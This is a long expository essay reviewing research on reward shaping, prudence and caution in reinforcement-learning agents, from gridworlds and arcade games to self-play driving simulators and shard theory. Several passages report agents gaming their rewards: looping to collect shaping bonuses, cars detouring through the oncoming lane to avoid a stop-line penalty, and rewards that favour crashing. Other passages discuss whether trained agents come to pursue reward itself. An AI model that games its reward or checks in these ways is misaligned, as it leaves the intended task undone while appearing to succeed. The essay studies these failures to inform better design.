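The bonus has the same flaw as the reward that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle round in circles. An agent can step towards the goal, turn round, step back and turn round again. This loop takes six actions, because each about-turn needs two, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2, whereas reaching the goal earns at most 1 in task reward. The trained agents found better loops. In an episode that ran out of time, they collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses, compared with about 6.4 for stepping back and forth between two squares.

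These agents also had the lowest early death rate in the lava task, at 7.7%. Lava would have cut off their bonuses, so they had a reason to avoid it that was unrelated to the goal. Judged only by their accidents, they would have seemed the most prudent agents.

### A penalty beside the hazard

To mark the danger, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 on every square next to lava and trained ten more agents. Average success over training changed by 2 percentage points, with an interval from −29 to +32, and early deaths were 56.3%, compared with 53.3% for the plain version. So few runs cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but there is no sign that the penalty helped.

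The size of the penalties may explain this result. An agent loses about 0.118 when it enters a marked square and gets the same amount back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. Halfway to the goal, the lump sum for dying therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. The opening is also in the line of lava, so the penalty applies to the only way through. A potential of zero in the lava and below zero everywhere else can discourage an agent from going near the lava, but it cannot penalise the step into it.

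Adding 1 to the potential on every square where the episode continues would reverse the sign. With the shortest-path potential, a step into lava at the halfway point would then reduce the agent's reward by 0.5 instead of increasing it by 0.5. However, the last step into the goal would reduce the reward by 0.92, which is nearly all the reward for arriving.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only in the wall task, where they had a different problem. With the narrow view, three of the ten agents with shortest-path shaping never learned to reach the goal, although every unshaped agent did. Under a negative potential, an agent earns a small reward even for standing still (0.01 per step at the starting distance). The three agents collected more undiscounted reward when they ran out of time than when they reached the goal, about 2.6 against 2.1. The shift turned the reward for standing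 still into a small loss, but two of ten agents still failed, so that reward cannot be the whole cause. The rest is unknown.

### How far the lava result reaches

The death rates are exploratory, because the registered tests concerned the speed of learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report the deaths as estimates and make no formal claim about them. The largest differences are still unlikely to be due to chance. With the narrow view, straight-line shaping raised early deaths by 39 percentage points (interval 30 to 48), and the theory predicted an increase.

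How well the finding generalises is less clear, because the study covers only two small tasks and one algorithm with one group of settings. The agents had no memory, so an agent that turned away from the lava could lose track of it. The software also rescaled the rewards during training, which changed the size of the shaping signal. The effect might be much smaller with an algorithm whose critic learned faster, or in a task with a large penalty for dying.

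The lava task also requires little prudence, in the sense of accepting a loss now to avoid a later one. The start and the goal are in opposite corners, so the shortest route through the opening takes twelve moves, the same number as without lava. Agents trained without shaping therefore gave up nothing by staying safe. Shaping itself created the temptation by offering 0.5 immediately to an agent that could earn more by waiting.

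### Caution about things never seen

The lava agents could learn about the hazard by dying in it, but an agent that meets something entirely new has no such experience. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked in *Learning to Be Cautious* whether an agent could behave cautiously in new situations without being told which actions were safe.

The simplest task used images of handwritten digits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label out of ten and 0 for choosing a wrong one. An eleventh action, which can be seen as asking for help, always earned 0.25. Guessing therefore earns more on average only if the agent has more than a 25% chance of being right. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which no digit label is correct.

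An ordinary learner, which used a single network's estimate of each action's reward, asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. It had never needed help with digits, and it always took the action with the highest estimate, so one overly high estimate among the ten labels was enough to make it choose a label instead of asking for help, which was worth 0.25.

The alternative method trained 2,000 networks on the same digits. They differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the examples. All of them learned that asking for help earns 0.25, because that reward never varied. They had seen no clothing, so their reward estimates for the ten labels disagreed on those images. The algorithm then drew 20 networks at random, found the one that predicted the lowest reward for its current policy, and adjusted the policy to do better under that network. It repeated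 this 100 times with new draws. The resulting policy does well even if one of the networks with lower reward predictions is correct.

A single policy prepared for all the clothing images asked for help on 29% of them, while policies prepared separately for each image asked for help on 89%. The rates differ because of how the algorithm picks the worst network. For a whole collection, it picks the network with the lowest average predicted reward, which may still predict a high reward for a particular shoe. For a single image, it can pick the network that predicts the lowest reward for that image. On letters, the separate policies asked for help 68% of the time, and the exceptions were mostly letters that look like digits, such as o, s and l. On new images of digits, they asked for help no more than 2% of the time, so the method did not make the agent ask for help indiscriminately.

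Two harder versions tested whether the cautious policies responded to the stakes. In the first, the researchers removed the help action and set the rewards so that a random guess lost 0.1 on average whichever label the agent chose, but higher-numbered labels carried larger gains and losses. The cautious policies shifted towards low-numbered labels when they saw clothing. In the second, the researchers restored the help action, with a reward of 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and −1.22 when it was not. When help was available, the cautious policies asked for it with clothing much more often than the other policies did. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low-stakes labels instead.

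### A road with new obstacles

The image tasks involve a single choice with no delay, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a small driving task in which choices have later consequences. The driver follows a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, earning 1 for every space moved forward, losing 2 for every ditch space crossed, and losing twice the car's speed for driving over an obstacle. The driver can see two spaces ahead but can travel three spaces per step, so at full speed the car can reach an obstacle before the driver sees it. Braking takes effect only on later steps.

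Obstacles appeared only in the ditches in the training data, but they also appeared on the road in the test. Policies that relied on the networks' average estimate almost always drove at full speed, because in the training data speed on the road earned reward and no collisions happened there. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditches to collisions on the road, and the cautious method gave weight to those networks.

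These policies traded a small certain loss for protection against a larger uncertain one. A car that drives at 1 instead of 3 gives up 2 units of reward at every step. But the designers supplied much of what made this possible. They chose to optimise against the worst of several estimates and set the degree of caution by choosing how many networks to draw. They also gave the algorithm the exact rules by which the car and the obstacles move, so only the rewards were uncertain. The algorithm calculated its policy from these rules and the networks' estimates rather than learning from crashes.

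Ordinary training on the same rewards did not produce caution here. The caution came from a different objective, and the agent used estimates learned from data to determine where to apply it, without anyone labelling the help action or low speed as safe.

A further experiment shows how much the method depends on those estimates. With slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the digit images for training, the policies that optimised against the worst case were no more cautious than the rest, because the networks had too little data for their estimates to agree that asking for help was reliable. With 10% of the images, these policies were cautious again, even more so than with the full set.

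Mohammedalamen and colleagues set no reward for the unfamiliar situations and judged the agents' behaviour by whether it looked cautious. Their implementation also had to list every state and evaluate every policy exactly, which limits it to small problems.

### When no crash is on record

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested a similar idea in another driving task. A car can take a short route across three hazardous squares or a longer, safe detour. It crashes in about 27% of drives on the short route, a risk of about 10% per square if all three are equally dangerous. The short route still has the higher expected reward, so a risk-neutral agent is right to take it.

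The agents planned from a fixed set of past observations, which included the safe squares many times but each hazardous square only k times. Löhr and colleagues varied k and compared three agents.

The first agent used the observed crash rate as its estimate of the risk, maximised expected reward, and always took the short route. The second used the same estimate but minimised the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. It took the detour once it had enough evidence of crashes. Before any crash had been recorded, it estimated the risk as zero and so took the short route. If a square has a 10% crash risk, ten observations of it will include no crash 35% of the time, so a short record can easily make a dangerous square look safe.

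The third agent considered a range of crash probabilities, called a credal set, containing every probability that explains the observations nearly as well as the best estimate does. If "nearly as well" means making the data at least 5% as likely as the best estimate does, then after five crossings without a crash the set includes any risk up to 45%, and after fifty, any risk up to about 6%. Löhr and colleagues had this agent minimise the same measure of bad outcomes under the worst probability in the set. It never crashed at any value of k.

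The comparison separates two reasons for caution. When data are scarce, the third agent avoids the hazard because it might be worse than it looks. The agent still avoids the hazard when data are plentiful, because of the known chance of a crash, even though the short route has the higher average reward. The second agent responded only to the known chance of a crash, so it was least cautious where it had the least data.

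This result seems to conflict with the digit experiment, where scarce data removed the caution, but the data were scarce in different ways. In the driving task, only the hazard was poorly sampled. The agent knew the squares on the detour well, so it had a safe alternative. In the digit task, cutting the training data also weakened the evidence that the alternative was safe.

As in the 2021 study, the designers built the aversion to bad outcomes into the agents. The agents estimated crash rates by counting and then planned a route, with no deep network learning through reward, so the result concerns the decision rule. The experiment also used a single artificial task, although a larger map gave a similar result.

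A strongly risk-averse agent can still choose harm, depending on how risk is measured. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, penalised an agent for unpredictable rewards at each step. In one test, an agent on a grid lost 1 per step for at most 35 steps, gained 35 at the goal and lost 35 if it hit an obstacle. With a mild penalty, it took the shortest route through a gap between obstacles. With a strong penalty, the best policy was to go straight into an obstacle. Staying well away from obstacles until time ran out would also have lost 35, but a random move could have led to a worse loss, so crashing was more predictable. Cacciamani and colleagues computed these policies exactly, so poor learning was not the cause.

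### Agents that could not wait

Prudence sometimes only requires an agent to hold back. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small arcade games in which the obvious source of reward leads away from the best strategy. They used A2C, an actor-critic algorithm widely used at the time, and noted that existing modifications might solve these games. Their results are therefore mainly useful for showing how such failures arise.

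In the flower game, seeds grow into flowers whose value rises from 0 to 10 points. A new seed starts to grow once the agent has collected a flower and moved away. The best strategy is to let each flower mature. At first the agent moved clumsily, which gave the flowers time to grow, and its score rose as it learned where they were. Then it learned a route through all of them and got faster at following it. The flowers no longer had time to grow, and the score fell. The agent averaged 229 points over 150 games, while the best of six planning algorithms, which could simulate the results of their actions, averaged 605.

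Each collection brought an immediate reward, while the loss from collecting too early appeared only as a slightly smaller reward on the next round, which made it harder to detect. The agent's skill at collecting had changed how much a flower was worth, and to discover this it would have had to slow down and give up points for a while. As Bontrager and colleagues point out, most of the planners that scored higher than the agent probably did not account for this either, and they may have scored higher simply because they were worse at collecting flowers.

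A second game required payment in advance. The agent could hand points to one of three bankers and get more back later.

| Banker | Points paid | Points returned | Delay in steps | Value now of the return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 3.7 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8.2 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 4.0 |

Early in training, the agent ran into Blue, Red and Green by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them because each one immediately took points away. It gave up Blue first, then Red, then Green, and its score dropped. If the discount factor was 0.99, a common setting, the agent would have been right to give up Blue, whose later return is worth less than the points it takes away. It would have been wrong to give up Green and Red, which offers the largest net gain of the three.

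Later the agent rediscovered Green. It paid the banker, ran to a far corner of the board, waited there for the points to arrive and ran back to pay again. All five agents that Bontrager and colleagues trained did this, though not all of them chose the same corner. The walk took about as long as the delay, so arriving in the corner probably helped the agent predict the reward. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the superstitions that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in pigeons in 1948. The agent had learned to pay now for a later gain, but it associated the gain with a corner that had no effect on it, and the extra walking delayed its next investment.

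In a third game, each of the first nine mints earned a point, and the tenth killed the agent and took away 20 points. A waiter kept putting down more mints, so an agent that had filled up early could be trapped and forced to eat the fatal one. The safest plan was to eat late. The agent rushed to the first mints, then avoided the rest until they trapped it, and averaged −6. It had apparently learned that mints become dangerous, but not that it should save room for an emergency. Its training had not converged, so more training might have improved this score.

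### Carrying a late reward back to its cause

In the banking game, the agent had to connect a payment with a return up to 90 steps later. Discounting makes this connection harder to learn, but raising γ removes that obstacle. Other rewards that arrive in the meantime also make the connection harder to learn, and raising γ makes their effect worse.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied this problem with three-phase tasks. In one task, the agent can first pick up a key, but earns nothing for doing so. It then collects apples worth 5 points each for about 30 seconds, or about 450 steps at 15 frames per second. In the last phase, it can open a door to a further reward if it has the key. With γ = 0.96, a reward that far away has practically no weight. With γ = 0.998, it keeps about 40% of its weight, but so do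 many of the apples, whose number varies between episodes for reasons unrelated to the key.

A policy-gradient method cannot at first separate the key's contribution to the return from the rest. Hung and colleagues show that when the apple reward varies a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learning update is inversely proportional to that reward's variance. If the variance doubles, the method must average over about twice as many episodes to get an equally clear signal. In a related task, the variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points per episode, and none of the standard agents learned what to do in the first phase. On the key task, a standard agent with γ = 1 could learn to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, but did worse as the variation increased.

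Temporal value transport uses the agent's memory to link picking up the key to the reward behind the door, despite the apples in between. The agent stores a summary of each step. At the door, it needs to predict whether a reward is coming, and the most useful memory for this is whether it picked up the key. When the agent retrieves an early memory strongly enough, the algorithm multiplies the currently predicted value by a factor α and by the strength of attention to that memory, then adds the result to the reward at the earlier step. Picking up the key therefore earns an immediate artificial reward. The algorithm ignores recent memories because ordinary learning already handles short delays.

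The agent must first pick up the key by accident in a few episodes. From these it learns to recall the key when it sees the door, and only then can the algorithm send value back. Agents with value transport learned to fetch the key reliably, while the comparison agents did not. The artificial reward resembles a shaping bonus, except that the agent's own predictions determine when it receives the reward and how large the reward is.

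Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic with side effects. If the agent recalls an early moment, that moment receives credit even if it didn't affect the outcome, much like the corner in the banking game. In a set of ordinary tasks with short delays, adding the method made little difference to the agent's performance on many tasks and slightly worsened it on one. The method also learns slowly, whereas people can sometimes recognise a delayed cause after a single experience.

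In one variant, the first room contains a red key and a blue key. An agent that takes the red key loses 1 in the last phase, one that takes the blue key loses 10, and one that takes neither loses 20. With value transport, the agent learned to solve this task too, so the method can help an agent avoid a late loss as well as reach a late gain. But the loss of 1 also comes in the last phase, so the agent loses nothing at the moment it chooses. Tightening a loose wheel is harder to learn because the small loss comes immediately, like the payments to the three bankers.

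## Driving: how people write rewards, and what agents learn without them

A driver who slows down before a blind junction loses a second or two and may avoid a crash. A designer can train a driving agent to be this cautious by rewarding the habit itself, for instance with a bonus for keeping away from other cars, or by penalising only crashes and letting the agent learn which habits prevent them. Either way, the designer has to set the sizes of the rewards and penalties so that they produce sensible behaviour over a whole trip, and even experts often set them badly.

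### How experts judge a reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simpler task than driving. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

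Thirty people tried it. Most were doctoral students, and all had research experience or a thorough course in reinforcement learning. In explaining their choices, 83% ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave the better ones higher numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

One participant chose a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable by itself. If the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps, walking to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, one step without hunger or thirst earns 1, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9, for a total of −5.3. An agent that stays at the water for those nineteen steps earns 19 × 0.3 = 5.7.

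Of the thirty participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task when food and water were furthest apart. Almost all (97%) had shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

People usually find such numbers by trial and error, adjusting the reward until an agent trained on it behaves well. Booth and colleagues tested whether rewards tuned this way suit only the algorithm the designer used. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. When they changed the discount factor or the step size, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical order). Changing the algorithm had a similar effect on 107 rewards from the participants' sessions. With one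 of these rewards, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under one deep learning algorithm and 107 under another.

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so part of its effect is not overfitting. The score also covers all of training, so slow learning counts as failure. Of the 22 participants in the analysis, 15 were classed as having overfitted, but the criterion was loose. A participant met it if one of the rewards they had discarded did much better under any one of three standard algorithms.

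### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Scoring each moment of driving separately can also make an agent prefer crashing to staying parked. In Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for this fault in 19 publications. They examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between staying parked and driving until a crash halfway to the destination. Seven of those nine gave a higher return to the drive that ended in a crash.

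They then worked out how much risk each reward tolerates. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0, as in another of Knox's examples. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward favours setting off. The reward is indifferent when the probability p of success satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Counting half a trip for the crash itself, the car covers 5.5 trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km long, this reward approves of any driver who manages more than 55 km between crashes.

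For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the usual rate for that age group by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would still count as acceptable.

Agents trained on these rewards would not necessarily crash that often. In the example, a crash is worth 60 less than a successful trip, so the agent has a reason to drive carefully whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 60 times the drop in crash probability. The indifference point shows only when the agent should refuse to drive. Some of the tasks were also very different from driving on real roads, and one was a racing game. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting. Including it would usually make the rewards look worse, because the progress comes before the crash.

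Matching human drivers would take a much larger penalty. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites a US average of about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. If each 10 km trip is worth 10, a crash would have to return about −829,000. Training software can shrink such a penalty by clipping rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 is reduced to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

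An agent with a huge crash penalty might learn to stay parked, because early in training it crashes on most trips. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporarily smaller penalty then counts as shaping and leaves the final task unchanged.

### Rewards for careful habits

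At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, often rewarding habits that usually go with safe driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or keeping a distance from other vehicles. Knox and colleagues object that such habits are only means to an end, and that it is easy to think of situations in which they are dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. An agent that learns to avoid this penalty looks calm and careful on an ordinary road, but takes a greater risk to avoid a small loss when something goes wrong.

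In a reward function by Min and colleagues (2019), which Knox's lecture reproduces, the agent loses 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision, and gains 0.5 for each overtake. It also gains up to 1 per step for speed, so ten steps at the top speed of 80 km/h offset the penalty for a collision.

Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, and to keep any shaping separate from the true reward. Of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping, none separated the two or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One reported that, as a side effect, its cars missed the fastest line because they were rewarded for staying in the centre of the track.

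### Drivers that learn from each other

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. Several groups have used it to find out which driving habits agents learn when the reward leaves them out. An early example, *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020), used a few cars crossing small maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a far larger simulator, Gigaflow, in which agents drove 1.6 billion km during training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) adapted the Gigaflow approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia. The table lists what each group rewarded or penalised.

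| Matter | Pal and colleagues | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Sisask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | +1 at the destination | reward at waypoints and the final goal | +0.25 per waypoint |
| Collision | −1 | penalty, larger at high speed | penalty up to 1, plus a tenth of that for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −1 | penalty | same formula as for collisions |
| Abrupt driving | penalty for changing the controls sharply | penalty for high acceleration and jerk | up to −0.01 per step of high acceleration |
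| Progress | penalty for distance still to go | reward for forward speed, small penalty per step except when stationary | small reward for moving along the road |
| Lane position and direction | nothing | reward for keeping to the centre and facing the right way | reward for both |
| Reversing | nothing | penalty | no separate term |
| Crossing on red | nothing | penalty | penalty up to 1 |
| Giving way or keeping a safe distance | nothing | nothing | nothing |

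It is unclear whether Gigaflow penalizes running stop signs. The paper's main text mentions such a penalty, but its detailed list of rewards includes a penalty for red lights and not for stop signs. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and left stop signs out of their own reward.

Pal and colleagues rewarded their cars for the fewest specific driving habits. In a 100-step episode, a car that waits for ten steps halfway to its destination loses only 0.05 in reward. A car that crashes ends up nearly 2 worse off, because it loses 1 and misses the reward of 1 for arriving. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a crash by about 3 percentage points.

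The cars learned to use traffic signals, although these were not part of the reward. Each car received a number for each state of the signal, and the researchers worked out afterwards which number the cars treated as red. Cars ran red lights less often if they had trained in denser traffic or had less reliable distance sensors. A car with good sensors could sometimes cross safely on red, while a car with poor sensors slowed down well before the junction. The cars also formed lanes in dense traffic, and when there were eight cars, all of them kept to the right-hand side of the road. Yuan's news report (2020) also lists safety distances and behaviour towards pedestrians at crossings among the learned habits.

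This is good evidence that agents penalized for crashing can learn caution even when caution itself isn't rewarded. But Pal and colleagues stated the training objective as the total return of all the cars. A car that waits to let others pass can raise that total even when it gains nothing itself, so the cars' courteous driving may partly result from the objective.

### Caution with and without a reward

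Gigaflow's agents learned to merge from several lanes into one, give way before a left turn and avoid drivers who cut in, though none of these skills had its own reward. They also turned off their route when the researchers blocked the road 156 m ahead. Many of these skills became reliable only after 90 million km or more of driving. The collision penalty did indirectly reward slowing down, because it was smaller for slow crashes than for fast ones.

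Training agents to wait at red lights took extra measures. If the wait is long enough, an agent that discounts future rewards may prefer to run the light, take the penalty and reach its goal sooner. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training and dropped the per-step penalty for stationary cars, rather than raising the penalty for running the light. In tests, the trained agents also waited at much longer red lights, which the researchers attribute to the agents reacting only to the present situation. If so, their apparent patience is a habit that carried over to waits that training never made worthwhile.

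Sisask and colleagues tested whether agents learn driving habits they are not rewarded for. In 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line that required it to give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, behaviour changed in only one scenario. The agents had learned to avoid collisions, but apparently had not learned the right-of-way rule.

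The car was less consistent with pedestrians. It stopped 39% of the time when somebody was waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped 14% of the time, passed behind them 71% of the time and drove in front of them 15% of the time.

Rewarding a habit did not guarantee that cars learned it either. The simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the incoming lane, so some cars learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane. This loophole accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected on CARLA, a standard driving benchmark. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark's rule differed from the one used in training.

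The same study offers some evidence that cars drove more cautiously when collisions carried larger penalties. Each car received its own randomly chosen penalty weights and could observe them. At the full collision weight of 1, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2 from the reward, as much as eight waypoints add. At a weight of 0.1, it subtracts 0.2, less than one waypoint adds. Cars with collision weights below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a car by chance. Raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference, perhaps because cars gain little from hitting the kerb.

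Training on a greater variety of maps also reduces collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports at-fault collisions in 42.8% of tests for agents trained on 10 maps, 5.8% for 1,000 maps and 3.2% for 10,000, when a simple driver model controlled the other traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 10 maps reduced the rate to 33.1%, a much smaller improvement than adding more maps.

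### Simulated crashes and copied drivers

Like the agents in the earlier experiments, these drivers could learn from repeated crashes because every episode began with an undamaged car. In Pal and colleagues' simulator, a crash also stopped the car for the rest of the episode, as it did in Sisask and colleagues' for cars with a collision weight of at least 0.5. These cars received the penalty and lost their later rewards. Neither study varied the two separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the cars' caution. In most of these situations the harm follows the decision within seconds, so we can learn little from the results about prudence over longer delays.

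If every car runs on the same network, training one car to brake more readily also makes the others brake more readily. A car can then pull out in front of traffic that has priority and rely on that traffic to slow down. The cars behind the stop lines did this in 59% of cases. A human driver on the main road might not brake. In CARLA, where fixed rules control the other traffic, Sisask and colleagues' policy sometimes failed to stop and caused dangerous situations. At other times it met an oncoming car while overtaking, both braked, and neither moved again.

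Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to prevent this dependence. They hid each driver's penalty weights from the others, occasionally blinded up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles, and had up to 10% brake without warning. Their best-known result, more than 3 million km between incidents, still comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the agent, all set to put safety first. The stronger evidence comes from a benchmark built from recorded traffic, where a driver model controlled the other cars. The agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of those collisions both avoidable and the agent's fault.

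Real people may respond differently from both copies of the agent and driver models, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play agents may fail to coordinate with them safely. Replaying recordings doesn't solve this. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains camera-based agents to copy a Gigaflow-style teacher, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a car that learns to slow down for them cannot learn how they would respond.

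## How to tell a prudent heuristic from a learned shortcut

Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines to find out whether their simulated cars followed the right-of-way rule. The same method works for any agent that looks careful in training. A tester changes one feature of the situation and records whether the agent's caution changes. To choose the right feature, the tester needs to know what the rival explanations of the caution predict.

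### Three accounts of a careful agent

In Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory, an agent consists of many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend.

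On this account, the delivery robot learns a collection of heuristics, such as stopping when something wobbles and continuing when the depot is near. The best argument for this account is that it closely matches how policy-gradient training works, by making actions more likely in situations like those where they led to reward. The account also explains how caution could generalize. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) suggests that someone who already runs from wolves can easily learn, after one fright from a bear, to run from large furry animals in general.

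Shard theory's breadth is a weakness. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic review, reports that it is difficult to derive falsifiable, non-obvious predictions about policy-gradient agents from the theory. Shard theory also allows shards to influence a planner, so its supporters could accept much of the planning account. Only a narrower version, in which the heuristics act directly on the choice, makes predictions that differ from those of the planning account.

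The case for look-ahead planning is strongest where situations vary endlessly and mistakes are irreversible. A robot that has learned how quickly a wobble gets worse can handle a combination of repair cost and distance that it has never encountered. But it is less clear how training would produce such an agent. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* questions why policy-gradient updates would improve a search procedure instead of adding more local rules. The review also speculates that a competent planner might unlearn its old heuristics. Its behaviour would then depend on a few goals, and a small error in one could have large effects.

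A robot that responds to an incidental cue has learned even less. If every loose wheel squeaks in training, a robot that reacts to squeaks earns the same return as one that responds to the danger itself, so the reward cannot favour the second. The squeak rule probably also takes up less of the network, and training may find it earlier. But as training covers more kinds of situation, fewer cues coincide with the danger every time, and an agent that relies on an unreliable one loses reward.

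### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The planning account does not specify what the agent is planning for. Turner argues that it is usually not reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. The robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that aim. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited this argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

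Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that aim at it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal.

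Critics respond that reward does not always match the task, because real reward signals contain errors. Wherever these errors occur in training, an agent that understands its situation and aims at reward will earn more than one that aims at the task, so gradient descent will tend to favour the first. Turner partly agrees. He writes that training on many tasks may strengthen reward-directed thinking on all of them, but strengthen thinking specific to mazes or sonnets only on those tasks. He considers reward only one of many aims that could emerge, however.

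Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the best policy for their reward. Turner answers that these proofs assume far more exploration than is realistic, since an agent that tried every action would quickly destroy itself. Simulated learners that stop sampling an option after bad luck also explore less than the proofs assume. His argument is weaker for agents with built-in planning. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* cites MuZero and EfficientZero, which appear to search for actions with a high predicted value.

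In the loose-wheel example, this dispute matters when the reward changes. A robot that pursues reward should stop making repairs as soon as it learns that they are no longer rewarded, while one that has come to value sound wheels should continue. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, doubts that designers can control which aim results. He discusses a proposal to make an AI care about diamonds, partly through reward shaping, and expects the AI to acquire only fragmentary values that correlated with the training objective. Something other than diamond would probably satisfy them best. Similarly, a robot trained through reward shaping to look after its wheels might come to value tight bolts and tighten them until they break.

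### What the accounts predict under five tests

In the first four tests, the agent's parameters stay frozen so that it cannot learn the right answer during the test. The agent must also be able to observe what has changed. If the robot cannot observe that a repair has become more expensive, its failure to respond is not evidence of how it chooses.

The first test varies the cost, the harm and the delay around the break-even point, where γ^k · p · H = c. At γ = 0.99, avoiding a certain loss of 20 after fifty steps justifies a repair cost of up to 12.1. A planner that weighs outcomes by discounted return should tighten when the cost is below about 12.1 and drive on when it is above. It should also respond equally to doubling the cost, halving the harm or adding 69 steps of delay, because each change halves the ratio of benefit to cost (0.99^69 is about 0.5). A set of heuristics may respond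 well to cost but ignore delay, particularly if delay hardly varied in training. A robot that follows a cue should respond to none of the three.

How sharply the robot's choices switch matters less than whether they switch at roughly the right repair cost. When the cost is 12, the wrong choice leaves the robot only 0.1 worse off, compared with 11.1 when the cost is 1. Training therefore does little to correct mistakes near the break-even point, and even a good learner may choose almost at random there.

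The second test separates the cue from the harm. The tester plays a squeak while the wheel is secure, then presents a loose wheel that makes no noise. A robot that relies on the squeak should stop in the first case and keep going in the second, while the other two should do the reverse. But the heuristics also depend on some cue, such as wobble, so the result applies only to the cue tested.

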